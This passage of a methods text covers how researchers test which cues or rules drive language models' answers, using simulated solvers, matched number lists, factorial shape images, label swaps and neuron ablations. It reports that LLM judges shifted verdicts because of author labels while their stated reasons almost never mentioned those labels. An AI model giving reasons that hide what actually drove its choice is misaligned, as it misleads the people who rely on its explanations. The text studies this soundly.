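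If the average R² were 0.80, a fit of 0.867 to a language model's answers would mean little, because the forest would predict almost any rule nearly as well. If the average were 0.30, the same fit would show that the model's answers are unusually predictable from the features. The result would depend on the choice of rules. For prospect theory, restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 with small changes in how the paper generated the invented answers.

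### Recovery tests

A recovery test checks whether the method gives the right result when the researcher already knows the rule. The researcher writes programs that solve the task in different ways and treats their answers exactly like a language model's. Tan and colleagues' test with the weights of 3, 1 and 1 was one, and Hooker and Mentch used the same approach to show the faults of permutation importance. For the subsequence task, useful simulated solvers would include the following.

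| Simulated solver | What its results would show |
|---|---|
| Always correct | Whether a high fit can distinguish heuristics from a sound method |
| Correct, with random slips | How far random mistakes lower the fit |
| Counts record highs | Whether record highs and greedy length get the credit |
| Uses beam search | Whether the forest can distinguish it from an exact method |
| Gives the last digit of the sum | Whether a rule outside the features produces a low fit |
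| Exact on short lists, record highs on long ones | Whether a change of method is visible |

Each solver should answer each of the same 428 lists 256 times, with enough random variation to match the language model's variance within lists. Otherwise, a difference in fit could come from different noise ceilings. The researcher then uses the same features, forest settings and splits, and records the fit and the importance scores.

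If the solver that counts record highs gets a high fit but the importance scores favour beam search, the ranking can't be trusted for the language model either. If the beam-search solver and the always-correct solver get the same fit and the same ranking, this forest can't distinguish between those two explanations. The researcher would then need different features, or lists for which the two methods give different answers.

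A language model's results could also match a simulated solver's by coincidence, since the model may follow a rule that nobody simulated. A match on individual answers is less likely to be a coincidence, especially on lists where the simulated rule gives the wrong answer.

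## Does changing a feature change the answer?

A feature can predict a model's answers without affecting them, because it may only be correlated with the feature the model uses. To test whether it has an effect, a researcher has to change the feature, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes. This is easy for a label or the order of two names, but hard for most features of a list of numbers, because changing one number changes many features at once.

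### Association and effect

Suppose a model counts record highs, and a researcher regresses its answers on the longest rising run alone. Lists with long rising runs tend to have more record highs, so the slope will be positive even though the model ignores runs. If the answer is a weighted sum of the two features,

slope = effect of the run + effect of record highs × (covariance of the two features / variance of the run)

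The first term is zero here, so the whole slope comes from the second. Adding record highs to the regression removes the second term, but researchers can only do this for features they have measured. If they instead set one feature independently of everything else in the input, its covariance with unmeasured features is zero too.

Sometimes two features are so closely correlated that no regression can separate them. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, showed vision-language models 500 pictures of two shapes and asked which shape was in front. The front shape was always drawn larger, and picking the shape with the larger visible area gave the right answer on 98.6% of the images. InternVL3-8B answered 90.3% of the questions correctly, and its answers matched this size rule on 90.1%. The model could have judged by size or by which shape covered the other, and a regression would fit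 almost equally well with either.

A researcher can give a language model the same input twice with one thing changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the parameters that had misled Gemma. A researcher can also assign each instance one of a feature's two values by coin toss. The feature is then unrelated to the rest of the instance except by chance, so both the difference between the two groups' average answers and the feature's regression coefficient estimate its average effect on the answer.

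### When one edit changes a dozen features

Editing a number list rarely changes only one feature. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, replacing 797 with 300 raises the number of record highs from 1 to 3. It also changes the mean, the median, the range, the share of steps that rise, the share of pairs that rise and the correct answer. If the model's answer rises from 3 to 4, the cause may be one of these other changes rather than the record highs.

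A matched pair of lists avoids much of this. One way to make a pair is to reverse the list, then swap the largest number with the smallest, the second largest with the second smallest, and so on. The example becomes 452, 606, 797, 476, 335.

| Feature | Original list | 797 replaced with 300 | Matched list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct length | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Record highs | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Record lows | 3 | 1 | 2 |
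| Longest rising run | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Steps that rise | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Pairs that rise | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Mean | 533.2 | 433.8 | 533.2 |
| Range | 462 | 306 | 462 |

This works for any list of different numbers. Every increasing subsequence of the original corresponds to one of the same length in the matched list, so the correct length stays the same. The longest runs, the share of rising steps and the share of rising pairs don't change either. A model that solves the problem correctly should give the same answer to both lists, while a model that counts record highs should answer 1 and then 3.

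Record lows also change, and the longest increasing subsequence moves from the end of the list to the beginning, which could affect the answer if the model gives more weight to early rows. With many pairs, the researcher can regress the change in the answer on the changes in the features that still differ, and the features that stay the same drop out of the regression.

The researcher could also build a balanced set of lists, each ten items long with a correct length of 4. They would generate random lists until there were 50 for each combination of one, two or three record highs with a longest rising run of 2, 3 or 4. Across these 450 lists, the number of record highs would be uncorrelated with the length of the longest rising run. But an unmeasured feature could still differ between the groups, because the researcher would have selected the lists rather than assigned the features. The balanced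 subset of entity pairs that Lehmann and colleagues used has the same weakness.

The number of record highs is the same as the greedy length, so no design can separate the two. Other pairs of features can be varied separately, but only within limits. For example, record highs form an increasing subsequence, so their number can't exceed the correct length.

### Crossing the cues

Images of simple shapes allow much more control, and Zhang used them to build a factorial experiment, in which every combination of features appears equally often. The front shape was either larger or smaller than the back one, and either lower or higher in the image. There were 100 scenes for each of the four combinations, and each scene had a twin in which the two shapes swapped places in depth. This made 800 images, with two questions about each.

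Of size, height and occlusion (which shape covers part of the other), only occlusion can predict the right answer in this set. Every image also contributes to the estimate for every cue, which is more efficient than running a separate experiment for each cue.

Zhang then fitted a probit regression:

probability of saying that the shape in question is in front = Φ(constant + b₁ × occlusion + b₂ × height + b₃ × size)

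Each cue is +1 if it suggests that the shape is in front and −1 if it suggests the opposite. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. Because coefficients inside Φ are hard to interpret, Zhang mainly reports each cue's average effect on the probability, in percentage points. The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first.

| Model | Occlusion, direct | Occlusion, after reasoning | Height, direct | Height, after reasoning |
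|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.5 | 13.3 | 91.5 | 41.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.3 | 36.9 | 70.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 19.2 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 10.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.2 | 50.1 | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.7 | 54.6 | 26.0 | −16.5 |

A positive height effect means that the model tends to treat the lower shape as closer. In photographs, the lower object often is closer, because nearby objects on the ground appear lower in the frame. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed this rule on 95.6% of the questions when it answered directly, and only 53.4% of its answers were correct. The effect can't come from size or occlusion, because the design made height independent of both.

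Written reasoning weakened the height effect in all 13 open models that Zhang tested. That helped models such as InternVL3-8B, whose accuracy rose by 4.8 points, but Molmo relied much less on occlusion, and its accuracy fell by 13.1 points.

A feature's coefficient and its effect in points can change by different amounts. On Zhang's scale, which doubles the probit coefficients, Qwen3-VL-8B's weight on occlusion fell from 2.79 to 1.78 when it reasoned first, but occlusion's effect on its answers hardly changed. Extra randomness in the answers shrinks all the coefficients, while a weaker height cue lets occlusion change the answer more, so the two can offset each other. A researcher who compared only the coefficients would wrongly conclude that the model relied much less on occlusion.

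Zhang ran the same regression on the last spatial relation that each model wrote before its conclusion. Among the questions where Molmo stated a relation, the effect of occlusion was 75.5 points in its direct answers, 86.6 in the written relation and 51.7 in the final answer. Molmo's reasoning therefore used occlusion, the valid cue, more than its direct answers did, but the effect fell between the written relation and the final answer. Zhang also inserted a true statement such as "F is in front of K" into the reasoning. Molmo answered 99.0% of questions correctly when they repeated the statement, but only 17.1% when they asked whether K was behind F.

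Larger models can do much better, though size alone isn't enough. Qwen3-VL-32B was 96.3% accurate when answering directly, while InternVL3.5-38B still named the lower shape as closer on 84.9% of questions. Five of the six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra, scored at least 99% on a similar set of 800 questions.

### Swapping labels

Labels are among the easiest features to change, because a researcher can attach any label to any text. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two responses and give a reason, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. A sentence after the responses labeled each one, for example as written by a human or by a language model. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

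The figures below are for the stories. They measure how much more often, in percentage points, a judge chose the first response when it had the favoured label. A figure of 30 means that swapping the labels changed at least 30% of the verdicts. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

| Judge | Shift towards "human" over "language model" | Reasons that mention it | Shift towards "2025" over "1950" | Reasons that mention it |
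|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Describing the authors as educated or uneducated had the largest effect, shifting Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points. The model mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons. Labels for the author's gender shifted choices by no more than 6 points, with no consistent preference. With 100 pairs, shifts of that size could easily be chance. Some source-label effects are no larger, such as GPT-4o's 6-point preference for "human" answers to factual questions.

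A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its choices. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. So a judge's stated reasons are a poor guide to which labels affect its choices, whether they mention a label or omit it.

A regression on real labels would be much less informative. Experts probably write better answers than other people, so a judge that ignored the labels would still tend to prefer experts' answers. Marioriyad and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the labels and keeping the text the same.

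However, an effect isn't always an error. A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, and a careful judge could reasonably take that into account. The date is a weaker reason to judge a story differently. The judges are also older models, so current models may shift by different amounts.

### Different edits for the same feature

A swap measures the effect of a particular edit, which may differ from the effect of the feature the researcher had in mind. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and legal problems. They used a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement to indicate that the user was Black or White. For each type of cue, they measured how much each answer differed from the answer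 to the same question with no cue.

The four cues did not all change the answers in the same way, which suggests that they conveyed more than race. The changes produced by different lists of names correlated at about .99, but the correlation was about .84 between names and explicit statements, and only about .49 between dialect and the other cues. On average, how the researchers indicated race mattered more than which race they indicated. Changes for Black and White users correlated at about .98 when the type of cue was the same, while changes for the same group correlated at about .66 across types of cue.

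The choice of cue also affected conclusions about bias. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often produced one. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the inconsistency partly to other linguistic features that come with each cue. For instance, translating a question into another dialect changes its grammar and wording as well as what it suggests about the user.

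Changing a feature in several ways can help test whether it affects the answer. In a number list, a researcher could raise the number of record highs by lowering the first number, making a matched list, or moving one large number to the end. If the answer rises in all three cases, record highs are a more likely cause than something peculiar to one edit.

### Predicting errors on new data

If a model relies on a cue, it should make more mistakes when that cue is misleading. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested whether measurements of this reliance can predict which vision-language models will do badly on new images. The models answered questions of the form "is there a [object]?", and one cue was the rest of the scene. For example, a desk with a keyboard suggests a mouse, even if there isn't one.

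To measure reliance on the scene, they digitally erased an object from 100 images, left the objects that usually accompany it, and asked whether the erased object was there. They then asked about an unrelated object that was also absent:

reliance = error rate for the erased object − error rate for the unrelated object

The second question is a control. A model that says yes to everything gets both questions wrong, so its reliance is zero. The predicted error on a new set of questions is

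predicted error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of questions where the cue misleads

Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 0.4, while model B has 10% and 0.1. If the scene misleads on 10% of questions, the predicted errors are 9% for A and 11% for B. If it misleads on 80%, they are 37% and 18%, so B is the better choice. Mohammad and Younis estimated the share of misleading questions with separate detection software, which needed 650 to 1,200 labelled examples for calibration. The candidate models didn't have to process any of the new images.

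Reliance on a feature often predicted a model's errors on new images. One test used photographs of objects with a handwritten sticker naming something else. Reliance on words pasted into other images predicted how much the stickers would mislead each model, with a rank correlation of .93 across nine models not used to design the score. Reliance on the scene also predicted which of 18 models would report absent objects in unedited photographs, with a correlation of .78, or .77 after accounting for each model's general tendency to answer yes. On a third benchmark, that tendency alone predicted errors better than reliance did (.70 against .59).

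Mohammad and Younis then used the scores to choose a model for new images, fixing their choices in advance. The cue was misleading on 80% of the questions. On the Objects365 and OpenImages collections, the model with the lowest ordinary error was wrong 30.4% of the time, while the model their method chose was wrong 18.8% of the time. They had also predicted an improvement on a third collection, COCO, but the two choices had similar error rates there (6.6% and 6.4%). Most of the models had little trouble with the misleading questions in COCO.

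Measured reliance can therefore have practical value, but simpler methods sometimes worked as well. On the original test sets from Objects365 and OpenImages, it worked equally well to always use the model that answered yes least often to the hardest questions in an existing benchmark. Across 78 test sets of various kinds, though, the model chosen by that rule had an error rate averaging 4.4 points above the best model's, compared with 2.2 points for the reliance method. The predicted error rates were also too high, by several times on COCO, so they are more useful for ranking models than for forecasting how often one will fail.

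The subsequence task would allow a similar test. A researcher could measure how much each trained model's answers change with the number of record highs on matched lists, then predict which model will do worst on lists with few record highs but a long increasing subsequence.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also intervene on the model's internal calculations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this with four language models that answered short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Their main analysis, of Llama 3 8B, had three stages.

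First, they looked for the parts of the model that affected its answers. They recorded its internal activity on one problem, inserted the activity of a single part into its calculation for another problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They then repeated this for individual neurons, the model's smallest processing units, and found that about 200 in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

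They then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. Many neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made those numbers more likely. Others responded when the first number was even. For each operation, a program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

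Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and usually fell less on other problems. The model still answered many of these problems correctly because several rules supported each answer. When they disabled neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem, accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every training stage they tested.

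A regression on outputs could not have shown any of this. The model had correctly answered the problems used to find and disable the neurons, and a surrogate fitted to correct answers is the same whatever method produced them. Evidence from inside the model can distinguish two methods that always give the same answers, which Hoffman thought no set of ratings could do.

Not all internal evidence is causal, however. Researchers commonly train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the model's internal activity. Like a regression on inputs, a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Zhang found that when models answering the questions about shapes wrote a false statement about which shape was in front, a probe could still identify the right one with 88% to 93% accuracy in three of the models. But shifting the internal activity in the direction the probe had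 identified didn't improve the models' accuracy overall.

Blocking connections inside the models was more informative. When seven models answered directly, cutting off the image from the rest of the calculation changed 27% to 54% of their answers. After the models had written their reasoning, cutting off the image changed only 2% to 9%, while cutting off the last relation they had written changed 10% to 24%. By that stage, the answers depended more on the text the models had written than on the image.

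The arithmetic results also depend on a list of rules that people chose, so the program could find only rules that someone had thought of, just as a surrogate can use only the features it receives. The models Nikankin and colleagues studied process a number such as 226 as a single unit, and models that process one digit at a time may calculate differently.

A set of many heuristics can also be hard to distinguish from a correct algorithm. A neuron for answers from 150 to 159 and another for answers ending in 8 would together identify 158 exactly. If such neurons covered every case reliably, they would form a correct method, even though each one follows only a rough rule. The case for heuristics therefore rests partly on the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that, for the incorrect ones, the relevant neurons gave slightly less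 total support to the right answer, though there were no fewer of them.
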